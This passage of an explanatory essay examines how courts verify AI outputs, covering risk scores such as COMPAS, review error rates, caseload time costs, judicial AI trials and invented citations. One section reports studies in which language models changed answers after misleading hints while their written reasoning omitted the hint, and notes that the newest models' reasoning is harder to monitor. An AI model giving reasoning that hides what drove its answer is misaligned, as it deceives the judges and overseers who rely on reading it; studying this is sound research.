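Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies and ask whether people working with the AI outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone. In 21 tests they did not. In three they did, but they did as well when shown only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the other five, the only tests in which the explanation allowed verification, people with the AI outperformed both. The pattern is striking, but five successes is a small number, and the list isn't independent proof because Fok and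 Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known.

The Los Angeles results fit the theory reasonably well. A quote with a page number makes an answer easier to check, and the assistant helped most where students would otherwise have had to search the file for a fact. Worledge and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. Highlighting passages in the complaint cut the time they needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

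A citation helps less when the answer depends on a comparison. Fok and Weld imagine software that claims to have found the shortest route to any of three exits. Seeing only that route isn't enough to verify the claim, because a person needs to see the best route to each exit. A draft that accepts the company's evidence also depends on a comparison, so to verify it, the judge has to see the defendant's evidence too.

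### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Better tools make fewer errors, but the errors that remain may be harder to notice. Most of the evidence comes from visual search experiments, in which people look for a weapon in an X-rayed bag or a letter T among Ls. In some, people miss about 10% of the targets when targets are common and 30% to 40% when they are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

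*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It distinguished how well people can tell targets from everything else (sensitivity) from how much evidence they require before reporting a target (the criterion). When targets became rare, people required much more evidence, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The shift was not reliably smaller among radiologists and security officers than among novices. Small studies tended to report larger effects, so the true average effect may be smaller, but its direction was consistent.

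A shift in the criterion can be costly even for a reviewer whose skill stays the same. In the standard model,

sensitivity = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For the reviewer in the first table, who caught 70% of the errors with false alarms on 4.4% of the correct answers, sensitivity is about 2.2. If that reviewer becomes more cautious about objecting, and the false-alarm rate drops to 1%, the detection rate falls to roughly 45%.

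The caution may still be sensible. Suppose a better tool gives 1,000 answers and only 10 are wrong. With the old criterion, the reviewer would catch seven errors but make about 44 correct answers wrong. With the stricter one, they would catch four or five errors and make about 10 correct answers wrong. Even then, there would be more errors after the review than before it, unless the reviewer changed only answers that the sources contradicted. A false alarm would then waste little but time, so the reviewer could question more answers.

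Fok and Weld propose judging a person's reliance on a tool by what the person could expect beforehand. If the tool is right 99.999% of the time and the person only 60%, accepting its answer is reasonable even when it turns out to be wrong. By that standard, a clerk who stops checking a nearly perfect tool may not be over-relying on it, but then nobody is looking for its remaining errors.

The tendency to miss rare targets may not be as strong in reading legal drafts as it is in visual search. In visual search, it is stronger when people learn after every attempt whether they were right, which court staff rarely do. In some classification tasks without such feedback, people start to count milder cases as targets when targets become rare, so a clerk who hardly ever finds a serious error might begin to flag trivial ones. Attention may matter as well as the standard people use to decide what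 counts as an error. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most misses to wandering thoughts.

One remedy is to plant known errors in the work. Airport screening systems already do this by adding images of weapons to scans of real bags. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter that appeared in a tenth of the displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained the letter, the students found more of the real targets, with no significant rise in false alarms.

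Later experiments suggested that the extra targets worked by making targets seem more common, and that they mainly helped people find targets with similar features. If this holds for text, planting invented cases in drafts would keep clerks alert to invented cases but do little to help them notice omitted evidence. A court would need to plant the kinds of error its tool makes, and make sure none reached an issued judgment.

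Adding a second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If two clerks each caught 70% of errors and missed different ones at random, together they would catch 91%. If they missed exactly the same errors, they would still catch only 70%. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a study of people classifying images of blood cells, explains that reviewers who see the same stream of mostly normal cases can develop the same bias, so their misses overlap. The clerks' misses would probably overlap less if the second clerk had a different task, such as listing the evidence in the file before seeing the draft.

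## When the model's own workings cannot be inspected

A clerk can check a quotation against the original judgment without knowing anything about the software that supplied it. A risk score has no original to check against, so a reviewer who doubts the score has to examine how the software calculated it. Some software makes this examination impossible.

### A score that a lawyer can recompute

The Public Safety Assessment uses nine facts about an arrested person to estimate three risks before trial: a missed hearing, a new arrest and a new arrest for violence. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the points for each fact. In an invented example, the police have arrested a 22-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one misdemeanour conviction, for which he did not go to jail, and he missed a hearing last year.

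| Fact | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | not counted | 2 | not counted |
| Charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | not counted |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | no flag |

Suppose the prosecutor had dropped the pending charge a week before the arrest, but the court's database still listed it. The defence lawyer can prove that the record is wrong and subtract the charge's points to show the judge how much the error matters. The total for a new arrest falls from 7 to 4, which lowers the score from 5 to 3. The score for a missed hearing stays at 4, because 3 points and 4 points convert to the same score.

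The lawyer can also challenge the formula. If the defendant had turned 23 the day before the arrest, his risk score for a new arrest would have been 4 instead of 5, and a judge may reasonably give little weight to a difference that depends on a birthday.

The same organisation's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) prohibits courts from calculating official scores by hand, because people make arithmetic mistakes. But every report must show the result for each of the nine factors, so anyone with the points table can check the computer's sum. The table doesn't show why a pending charge adds three points and a felony conviction only one. Testing those numbers takes data on many defendants, and the organisation recommends that courts run such tests locally before they adopt the tool or, if they can't, after a year of use.

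### What Eric Loomis could not see

Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences after a drive-by shooting, alleging that he drove the car. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report the judge received before sentencing included a COMPAS assessment, which rated Loomis a high risk on all three bar charts. The judge cited the assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history when ruling out probation. The two sentences totalled 11 years, including six in confinement.

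Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not tell whether the scores were accurate. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, treated the formula as a trade secret and did not disclose how COMPAS weighed the factors. An expert witness for Loomis testified that sentencing judges did not know whether the program compared defendants with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis believed COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed it only compared men with other men.

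In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Bradley, 2016), the state supreme court rejected Loomis's appeal without dissent. Writing for the court, Bradley pointed out that the report listed 21 questions with his answers, including that he had been arrested 12 times. Loomis could check those answers, and he had the same copy of the report as the judge.

That let Loomis check the input data, though this was a weaker check than the shoplifter's lawyer has. If one of the 21 answers had been wrong, Loomis could have corrected it, but he could not have shown how much, if at all, the correction would lower his score.

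The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS as one factor when they divert low-risk offenders from prison, assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, or set the conditions of probation. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor on supervision. The permitted and prohibited uses are hard to separate, since a judge who decides an offender is too dangerous to supervise in the community has usually decided on prison.

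Any sentencing report with a COMPAS assessment must also carry five warnings:

1. The company has relied on trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and determines scores.
2. The scores come from group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person.
3. Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
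4. COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a study to validate it for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
5. Its developers intended it for prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

A judge who reads the first warning learns that nobody in the courtroom can verify the calculation, but still has no way to verify it. The later experiment with Americans who had jury experience also suggests that such warnings affect confidence more than decisions.

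Bradley's more useful safeguard requires the judge to explain which other factors independently support the sentence. An appeal court can review those factors even if it can't review the score. Abrahamson agreed with the result in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* and added that judges who consider such a tool must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record.

Loomis's judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, which helped to get it upheld on appeal. Either the court did not need the score, or an unverifiable number lengthened a prison sentence and no one could have proved it. Bradley replies that judges without such tools often rely on intuition, which nobody can inspect either. That is a fair reason to give judges more information, but it is also a reason to choose a tool with a published formula.

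### A text with no list of weights

Publishing the formula would probably have answered most of Loomis's objection, because COMPAS seems to be little more than a weighted sum. Publishing a language model achieves much less, even when its developers release every number inside it, as some do. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a Chinese model that anyone can download, contains 685 billion numbers and uses about 37 billion of them to produce each word or part of a word.

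Each of those numbers contributes to text on every subject, in combination with billions of others, so none of them is the weight for a pending charge or a late payment. If the model wrote "The claim is in time", a clerk with enough time and the right computer could repeat the calculation and confirm that it produces those words, but still could not give the losing party a reason for that conclusion.

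AI2, an American research institute, goes further with its OLMo models by publishing the training data and code. Researchers can use these to check, for example, whether a model saw a particular statute in training, but a judge still can't learn from them why the model wrote a particular sentence.

### Four separate obstacles

People often call both COMPAS and language models "black boxes", a term that lumps together four obstacles with different remedies. None of these obstacles prevents a reviewer from checking a saved draft against the law and the case file.

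A system is secret when someone knows how it works but won't disclose it. Disclosure solves this problem, both for risk scores and for the software that assigns cases to judges. Secrecy makes it harder to check how the system produced its output. This does the most harm when the output is a prediction, because recalculating it is then almost the only way to check it in an individual case.

A model can be too complex to understand even after full disclosure. This is the main obstacle with language models, and India's draft ban on opaque systems addresses it. Here too, a reviewer cannot check the model's process but can still check its output. For example, a reviewer can find out that *Orme v Castell* does not exist without understanding any part of the model that generated the citation.

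In his April 2026 speech, Birss described variation in a language model's answers between runs. The answers vary because the model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software usually chooses partly at random among the likely ones. Users can often reduce this randomness, which makes the answers more repeatable but not more accurate.

A model can give different answers to the same question. This doesn't change a draft the judge already has, but it becomes a problem when a judge relies on an AI summary and doesn't save it. An appeal court that later asks the same question may get a different summary, so it cannot check the one that influenced the judge. The remedy is to keep a copy of the question and the summary.

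The fourth obstacle is that a tool can change without notice. A court may buy a legal research product from one company that adds its own instructions and search system to a model rented from another. Two Indian researchers warn in the Deccan Herald that such "wrappers" make it harder for a court to audit a tool and trace its data. If either company changes its part, the product can behave differently under the same name.

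Evidence that a tool is reliable may not hold for a new version. The Default Assistant's accuracy in the Los Angeles trial, for example, was measured with one model and one arrangement of search steps. A newer model would probably do better, but it might make mistakes on different requirements, and staff who had learned where the old one tended to fail would then check the wrong places. A court can reduce this risk by requiring suppliers to announce changes and by recording which version produced each output. Without that record, nobody can tell later which test results apply to which judgment.

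### Whether the model's written reasoning fills the gap

Many current language models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If those steps matched the computation, a judge could read them instead of the 685 billion numbers. Researchers call reasoning "faithful" if it reflects what led to the answer, whether or not the answer is right.

To test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, researchers usually ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that the user favours that answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably influenced it, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure, in which the answer changes to match a misleading hint while the written reasoning stays nearly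 the same and never mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 downloadable models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint's influence 39.7% of the time for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. The average for hints about what the user believed was 53.9%. An earlier study found rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both now old models.

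These percentages are rough. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The models also answered exam questions, not questions about a case file. Even so, the differences between models are too large to come from the scoring alone, so a court can't assume that one model's result holds for another.

By a keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their preliminary reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but a simpler explanation is that a short answer has less room for it. Either way, a judge who receives only the finished draft sees the less informative text.

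Even reasoning that mentions everything relevant may not show which parts affected the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each step by stopping a model before and after it, letting the model finish the problem 50 times from each point, and comparing how often it reached its original answer. In two similar-looking steps of one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made a mistake and should check. The first step made no difference, while the second raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to 94%.

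Du and colleagues then asked other language models to identify the important steps from the text alone. The more capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what the measurements allowed. A model specially trained for the task did reasonably well when the final answer was wrong but poorly when it was right. The experiments used small models and mathematics problems, and did not test human readers. But the results are a reason for caution about a draft ruling that gives five reasons, because the longest may convince a judge without being the one that produced the result.

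Written reasoning seems to matter more on problems the model cannot easily solve without it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links the role of this reasoning to task difficulty. Du and colleagues found that responses to the hardest problems almost always contained at least one step that changed the likely answer, while responses to easy ones often contained none. If this carries over to law, the stated reasons may be least informative in routine claims, where courts most want to use AI.

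The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) indicates that the visible reasoning of the newest models is becoming less informative about what they are doing.

The written reasoning can still help a judge. The judge learns something important if it shows that the model favoured the claimant because the clerk's question called the defendant dishonest, but learns little from finding no mention of such an influence. A judge can also treat the reasoning as a proposed argument and check it against the statute, the cases and the file. If every step holds and nothing material is missing, the conclusion is sound, whatever happened inside the model. In experiments, explanations likewise helped people most when they could check the answer.

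This method works less well where the law permits several results. Suppose a judge may reasonably award anything from $2,000 to $5,000 in legal costs, and a draft proposes $2,000 with respectable reasons. The low figure may really have come from a remark in the clerk's instructions that the winning party had been tiresome. Checking the sources would not reveal this, because they would all be accurate, and a draft proposing $4,500 would have passed the same check.

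A clerk can test a stated reason by changing the fact that supposedly decided the case. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes such a test. In the costs example, the clerk could delete the remark and ask again. In the invented debt case, the clerk could remove the sworn statement that the draft relies on. If the model still concludes that the company sued in time, the statement was probably not decisive. The clerk would need to run each version several times, because a single changed answer might be ordinary variation, so the test is practical for one doubtful point but not for every sentence in a ruling.

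### Formulas simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that courts should avoid the problem by using only models that people can read. With the law professor Brandon Garrett, she has called for a "right to a glass box" in criminal justice. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which Rudin and Garrett co-wrote, defines an interpretable model as a simple formula whose factors and weights are available. Such a formula treats identical cases identically, and people can debate it, test it for bias and correct it. The study also maintains that nobody has shown black boxes to be better in criminal justice.

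The evidence on predicting crime mostly supports Rudin. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report mixed results on whether complex models outperform older methods. They suggest that a defendant's record contains only a few kinds of information, such as age, past offences and pending charges, so a complex model can extract little more from it than a simple one. If a secret or complex score is no more accurate than a readable one, a court that uses it loses the ability to check the score and gains no accuracy.

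The argument doesn't extend to most of what courts now want from AI. Complex models show their largest gains on text, sound and video, and a nine-factor formula can't process a 55-page file or summarise a witness statement. Part of such a task can still be done in a form people can read. Young describes a method in which a language model translates a question into a short program, which a computer then runs. A person can inspect every step of the program, but the method fails on open-ended questions that don't translate into code, such as whether a witness's account is plausible.

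Manchanda and colleagues also asked how much of judges' own work a simple formula could reproduce. They analysed 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in cases involving the more serious misdemeanours in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. After a hearing, the magistrate either granted a personal bond, which requires no payment in advance, or set a sum that the defendant had to secure before release. Magistrates granted personal bonds in 17.5% of the cases.

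For each magistrate, the researchers generated every small decision tree that predicted the decisions nearly as well as the best one. A decision tree is a short series of questions, such as whether the defendant is under 25 or has a case pending, that ends in a prediction. About 18% of the decisions differed from what every one of these trees predicted. The researchers set those cases aside and fitted a new tree, at most five questions deep, to the rest. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the new tree matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions.

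That figure overstates how predictable the magistrates were, because the researchers had first removed the cases that the trees got wrong. Before the removal, the best tree matched between 61% and 99% of a magistrate's decisions, depending on the magistrate. A rule that refused everyone a personal bond would have matched 82.5% of all the decisions, so the researchers also scored grants and refusals separately and averaged the two. On that measure, the tree for one magistrate scored 93% and the tree for another scored 75%. Small formulas therefore match most of the decisions, but the share varies widely between magistrates.

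The formulas also revealed differences between magistrates that would not be visible in a single case. Magistrates' decisions matched their own earlier decisions in similar cases about 76% of the time, but they agreed with one another only about 55% of the time. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the trees for two magistrates predicted opposite results in 94% of cases. A readable model of one magistrate's habits would be easy to verify but still a poor rule for the county. The study also did not measure whether the decisions were good, so a formula that matches them may reproduce mistakes.

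The decisions that no tree explained are the most instructive for human review. The researchers read the records for 100 of them and traced every one to errors or omissions in the data. Some forms contained errors, including one with the boxes for both types of bond ticked. Other defendants had charges in another county that the database did not cover. In the remaining cases, the magistrate knew something about the events that the database did not record.

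Two of the cases were family assaults of the same legal class and looked alike in the data. In one, the defendant had threatened a woman and slammed a car door on her ankle. In the other, the defendant had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child. The magistrate granted a personal bond in the first case and refused one in the second. A formula that counts only the type of charge would give both cases the same score. But anyone can read the formula, so a judge can see that it ignores the severity of the violence and look for that in the file.

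## Caseloads, long files and the time that checking takes

A judge can look in the file for what a formula or a draft leaves out, but only if there is time to open the file. Two short formulas show how time and errors add up across a caseload:

review hours = cases × minutes per case ÷ 60

residual errors = cases × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

### One court's hours and missed defects

The Los Angeles court may send its staff 30,000 debt requests in a year. At four minutes each, reviewing them takes 2,000 hours, or about one attorney's working year. Law students who rechecked a sample for Worledge and colleagues needed 14.1 minutes per request. At that pace, the same caseload would take 7,050 hours, and the court would need roughly three more attorneys.

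The four minutes have to cover more than a dozen legal requirements and a file of about 55 pages. That leaves less than 20 seconds per requirement, or a little over four seconds per page.

If 4% of the 30,000 requests have a defect that should prevent judgment, there are 1,200 such defects a year. Reviewers would miss 324 of them if they caught 73%, as the unaided students did in the trial, and 216 if they caught 82%, as the students with the AI assistant did. These figures are only illustrative, because each rate is based on 11 reviews. The court's staff caught none of the six defects of this kind in the sample of requests, so the number missed may be much closer to 1,200.

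False alarms also take time. The 28,800 sound claims would produce about 5,200 false alarms a year at the students' rate of 18% without the assistant, and about 2,600 at their rate of 9% with it. If a second person needed ten minutes to resolve each one, the assistant would save the court more than 400 hours a year on false alarms.

### When AI saves time even after checking

AI saves time under full verification only if

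time to produce the output + time to check it < time to do the work unaided

The time spent correcting errors belongs on the left-hand side as well.

Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for tasks in which people can verify an answer faster than they can produce one. Finding a date in a long file is usually such a task. A clerk without help may have to search all 55 pages, while a clerk with the assistant opens the page it cites. In the Los Angeles trial, students with the assistant spent 34% less time on the last payment and the time limit, and about 30% less on the balance at write-off and the debtor's address. They saved only 7% on the credit agreement, which is usually easy to find, and 18% on the chain of companies that had owned the debt, which takes more reasoning. Neither of these savings was statistically significant.

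Even then, the quick check works only for claims that the cited page alone can confirm or refute. If the assistant reports that the file contains no evidence of a payment, the clerk has to search the whole file to confirm it. The clerk must also do this to be sure that no other page contradicts the cited one, as the bank statements did in the invented debt case.

The assistant brings this kind of review close to the court's four minutes. In the trial, students who used it spent about 37 seconds on each of the seven requirements, some of which combine several smaller checks. That is about 4.3 minutes per case, compared with about 5.8 minutes for students without it.

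Algorithms are less likely to save judges time on open legal questions. A language model can write an answer in seconds, but the judge then has to read the cases it cites, check that they are still good law and search for contrary decisions, which is most of the work the judge would have done without the model.

A summary is hardest to verify when nobody has read the file. A judge can find out what the summary omits only by reading the file, so a judge who reads the summary instead saves time only by not verifying it.

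### The verification-value paradox

Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that any efficiency lawyers gain from AI creates a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand, so the net value is often negligible. He bases this on the fact that language models cannot determine whether a statement is true, users can't see how a model reached its output, and lawyers must stand by the accuracy of everything they give a court.

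Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis in a commentary for general readers, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). He adds that the more people trust AI, the more damaging its mistakes become and the more important it is to check for them. According to LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, he also doubts that automated checking would remove the burden of verification, because the checking software may have the same flaws.

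The most detailed reply is Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), from a Canadian online legal magazine. It makes several objections:

- Lawyers already verify everything, including memos by junior colleagues, so AI doesn't create a new duty.
- Editing a reasonable first draft is faster than starting from a blank page, even with verification.
- Yuvaraj has no data showing that checking cases found by AI takes longer than checking cases found in other ways.
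- People make mistakes too, and specialised legal tools are better than the general chatbots behind many of the scandals.

A lawyer with more than 30 years in practice disagreed in the comments, arguing that someone who looks for an invented case will never find it and may take a long time to conclude that it doesn't exist. In the lawyer's view, ordinary research would never have turned up such a case. The lawyer added that checking must also cover what the AI omits.

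The time data that Slaw asked for now exist for at least one task. In Los Angeles, students who checked AI recommendations were faster and more accurate than students who worked alone, though the trial did not establish that they checked every recommendation fully. The paradox is therefore doubtful as a general rule. There is also no obvious reason why a date should take longer to confirm because software found it faster. However, Yuvaraj is probably right about open research and summaries of unread files.

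The comparison between AI tools and junior colleagues is only partly convincing. A judge who has worked with a clerk for a year knows which parts of the clerk's memos need a second look. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that lawyers lack this knowledge about AI tools, because nobody has measured where a given tool tends to fail on a given task. They must check everything or risk missing errors. An American ethics opinion, Opinion 512, lets lawyers verify less when earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the results, but few lawyers can run such tests, and the models keep changing.

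A court can test a tool once for all its judges, so it is better placed than a single lawyer. But testing would save English judges little checking time, because the current position statement requires them to verify every output, however reliable the tool is.

### A nationwide trial in Pakistan

Pakistan had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024, about 82% of them in its trial courts. It has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a trial of generative AI among 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judiciary. On average, these judges decided 115 cases a month and spent 16 hours a week on research and writing, which is less than 40 minutes per decision.

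The researchers built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It searches a collection of 129,235 Pakistani judgments and statutes before it answers, and its footnotes link to the passages it retrieved. The researchers randomly assigned the judges to three groups:

- 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and six 90-minute lectures on how to use it, including how to verify its answers.
- 180 judges received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
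- 182 judges took the general course and did not receive JudgeGPT.

Training on JudgeGPT greatly increased how often judges used it. Judges who attended lectures on the tool logged in about 56 more times than those without access, while judges who took the general course logged in about 10 more times than those without access.

The court records give the number of resolved cases by district, not by judge. Mehmood and colleagues therefore compared districts by the share of their judges who had received JudgeGPT and the lectures in the first class, in March 2024. In the median district, this share was about a fifth. The researchers estimate that such a district resolved 1,848 more cases a year than it would have with no trained judges, an increase of 6.3% over the average.

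This estimate is less certain than the size of the trial suggests. It uses court records up to the end of 2024, before the two smaller groups began their courses, so it doesn't compare the three groups. It is also surprisingly large. If the trained judges alone produced the gain, each resolved about 30% more cases, or roughly eight more a week, while sending JudgeGPT about five prompts a week. One good template can be reused in many cases, but other differences between districts may explain part of the increase.

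The chat logs record what judges asked JudgeGPT, but not whether they checked its answers. In nearly 60% of the prompts, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a law or procedure. In about a fifth, they asked JudgeGPT to do a substantial part of their own work, such as assessing what the right decision would be or writing the reasons with little guidance.

Judges who attended the lectures on JudgeGPT asked it fewer open legal questions than those who took the general course, and more often had it improve or summarise text. The lecturers had warned that open questions are especially likely to produce hallucinations, and the answers also take a long time to verify. Checking improvements to a judge's own text takes little time, because the judge knows what the original was meant to say and can compare the two versions. The course also presented summaries as a low-risk use, which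 is harder to accept when the judge has not read what JudgeGPT summarised.

### Why appeal rates do not count the errors

Appeals to other judges within the trial courts fell slightly as the share of trained judges rose, by about 0.15 per 1,000 resolved cases (less than 1%) for a 20-percentage-point increase in that share. The decline was no longer statistically significant after the strictest statistical corrections. Mehmood and colleagues take the result as a sign that judges did not sacrifice quality to resolve more cases.

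The appeal rate is a weak sign of how many errors a court makes, because people harmed by an error appeal only if they notice it and think an appeal is worthwhile. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 decisions contain an error, and one in 20 of the people harmed appeals. If another 18 people appeal against correct decisions, there are 20 appeals in total. If the number of errors then rises by half, to 60, there will be 21 appeals, a change that a court watching its appeal rate would hardly notice. In Los Angeles debt cases, where most defendants never respond to the claim, even that one extra appeal would be unlikely.

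Reversals by a higher court would be more informative, but Mehmood and colleagues expect to wait several years for enough of them. In the meantime, they had a language model compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the training. The model chose the later opinion in about 59% of comparisons for judges trained on JudgeGPT and 42% for judges without it. Two experienced Pakistani lawyers independently assessed a sample, and their pooled verdicts agreed with the model's choice about 71% of the time. These comparisons are better evidence about the writing than the appeal rate is, but they don't show whether the judge overlooked a document.

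### Records too large for anyone to read

More judges would give each Pakistani case more time, but in some lawsuits no realistic amount of time would be enough. An Australian class action accuses McDonald's and its franchisees of failing to pay managers for work before and after their rostered shifts. Lee (2026), in *Rogers v McDonald’s Australia Ltd (AI-use)*, describes information scattered across many business records, in quantities that "no judge, lawyer or party could sensibly absorb". The first trial is to last ten weeks in early 2028 and is meant to decide the claims of only seven people.

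Lee, the Federal Court judge managing the case, had heard that organising such records in earlier cases involved "vast" expenditure. In August 2026 he ordered the parties to consult technology experts about using AI to analyse the data, prepare chronologies and summarise documents, and to report back by 6 November. He required that people be able to trace the output of any method the parties choose to the original records, and to test and correct it "to some level". People must also supervise the method, and it may not decide anything of substance. Lee gave a similar direction in another complex class action.

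The phrase "to some level" is realistic. Under English guidance, judges should always read the underlying documents, but nobody could do that in the McDonald's case, with or without AI. Lawyers summarized such records by hand long before language models existed, and judges relied on the summaries.

A reviewer can still trace individual entries. For example, a clerk can compare the starting time of one manager's shift in the AI's table with the time in the original record. This finds wrong entries but not records that the software never collected. To find those, the clerk needs an independent total, such as the number of shifts on the payroll.

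*Federal Court rules on cost impacts of AI use* (Carolino, 2026) describes *Jahani v Qiu*, a dispute over deposits at a collapsed Australian property group. On 11 August 2026 the plaintiffs served summaries of more than 7,500 documents. AI had extracted the information, and the plaintiffs' solicitors had reviewed and corrected it by hand. Three days later the defendants received an updated version and the documents. The defendants had to check the summaries, and they found errors in spot checks, which the plaintiffs acknowledged but did not consider important.

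The trial was due to start on 28 September. At five minutes per document, a full check would have taken more than 600 hours, enough to occupy two lawyers full time past the trial date, and the defendants' lawyers also had to prepare for trial. The court moved the start to 1 February 2027 and ordered the plaintiffs to pay the costs of the postponement, largely because they had been late to disclose how much the exercise was growing.

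The judge, Cheeseman, did not object to the use of AI and suggested that the defendants could use similar tools for their own review, provided they checked the results against the documents. This would help them find discrepancies faster, but both sides' tools could make the same error, so somebody would still have to read at least some of the documents on which the tools agreed.

### More filings, and more to check in each

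Language models also help people produce the documents that courts have to read. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million US federal civil filings from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Average quarterly filings rose by only 2.9%, but filings by people without lawyers rose by 54.7%, from 4,152 to 6,423 a quarter, while filings by lawyers fell slightly. In two large categories of case, complaints with signs of AI drafting cited more authorities than other complaints. Courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others.

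Activity within each court's cases has also increased. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, counted docket entries, the items a court records in a case, such as motions, responses and orders. In cases involving people without lawyers, entries per court in the first 180 days were 158% higher by mid-2025 than their average before capable language models, and the cases were not ending any sooner.

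Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the increase. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that rising household debt and weaker federal enforcement could explain much of it, and that software for detecting AI text is unreliable. It also objects to treating poor people as the burden when companies use AI to file debt claims in bulk. These are good reasons not to blame people without lawyers, but they make little difference to how much judges have to read, since a judge has to deal with a motion whatever prompted it.

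AI drafting affects how much of that reading needs verification. Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, has seen pleadings from people without lawyers improve, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*. She also recalled a brief that seemed to make sense at first but cited cases that do not exist.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) identified more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations. They also gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting tasks. The share of invented citations fell from around 25% with early models to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. OpenAI has since released newer models, so the current rate may differ.

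The number of citations matters as much as the error rate. Liu and colleagues found that newer models cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which are harder to verify. A clerk who receives a brief with 30 citations instead of 10 has three times as many cases to look up, even if all of them are real.

Software can do part of this work. Liu and colleagues let GPT-5 search legal databases to find errors they had planted in briefs and false accounts of real cases. It found 84.4% of the errors, but its overall score implies that only about four in ten of its warnings were correct. A clerk would have to investigate the false warnings too. In ordinary briefs, where errors are rarer, an even larger share of the warnings would probably be false.

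### When checking becomes nominal

A check becomes nominal when the reviewer approves the output without enough time to compare it with the sources. A court can estimate how close it is to that point by dividing the minutes available per case by the minutes a full check takes. In Los Angeles, staff have 4 minutes per case and a full check takes 14.1, so they have 28% of the time they need. They could check about a quarter of the cases fully or all of them superficially. If filings rose by half and staff hours stayed the same, they would have 2 minutes and 40 seconds per case, or 19% of the time they need. Experienced staff may need less than 14.1 minutes, and the court can measure how long they take.

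The same reasoning limits how much time a court can expect to save. Suppose a judge takes 60 minutes to write a routine ruling unaided. With AI, producing a draft takes 5 minutes and a full check takes 40, so the court can save at most 15 minutes. If the administration then doubles the judge's caseload, each ruling gets 30 minutes, which leaves 25 for the 40-minute check. The judge can keep to that schedule only by skipping part of the check, even though nobody has said to do so.

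For long files, the most important figure is the time it takes to read the whole file. A judge with less time than that can check the statements in a draft but can't be sure that it omits nothing important. In the McDonald's case, no one has enough time to read the whole file, so the court needs a method that doesn't depend on one person doing so. In a 55-page debt case, the court can solve the problem by paying for more hours.

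The results of past reviews can also show that a check has become nominal. The Los Angeles court's reviewers missed all six serious defects in the sample. If they had been as good at finding such defects as the unaided students, this would have happened only about once in 2,600 attempts. The human check was already close to nominal for these defects before the court had any AI to verify. The court's records could not have revealed this, because they look the same whether a reviewer misses every defect or has none to find.

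## Auditing the system instead of checking every decision

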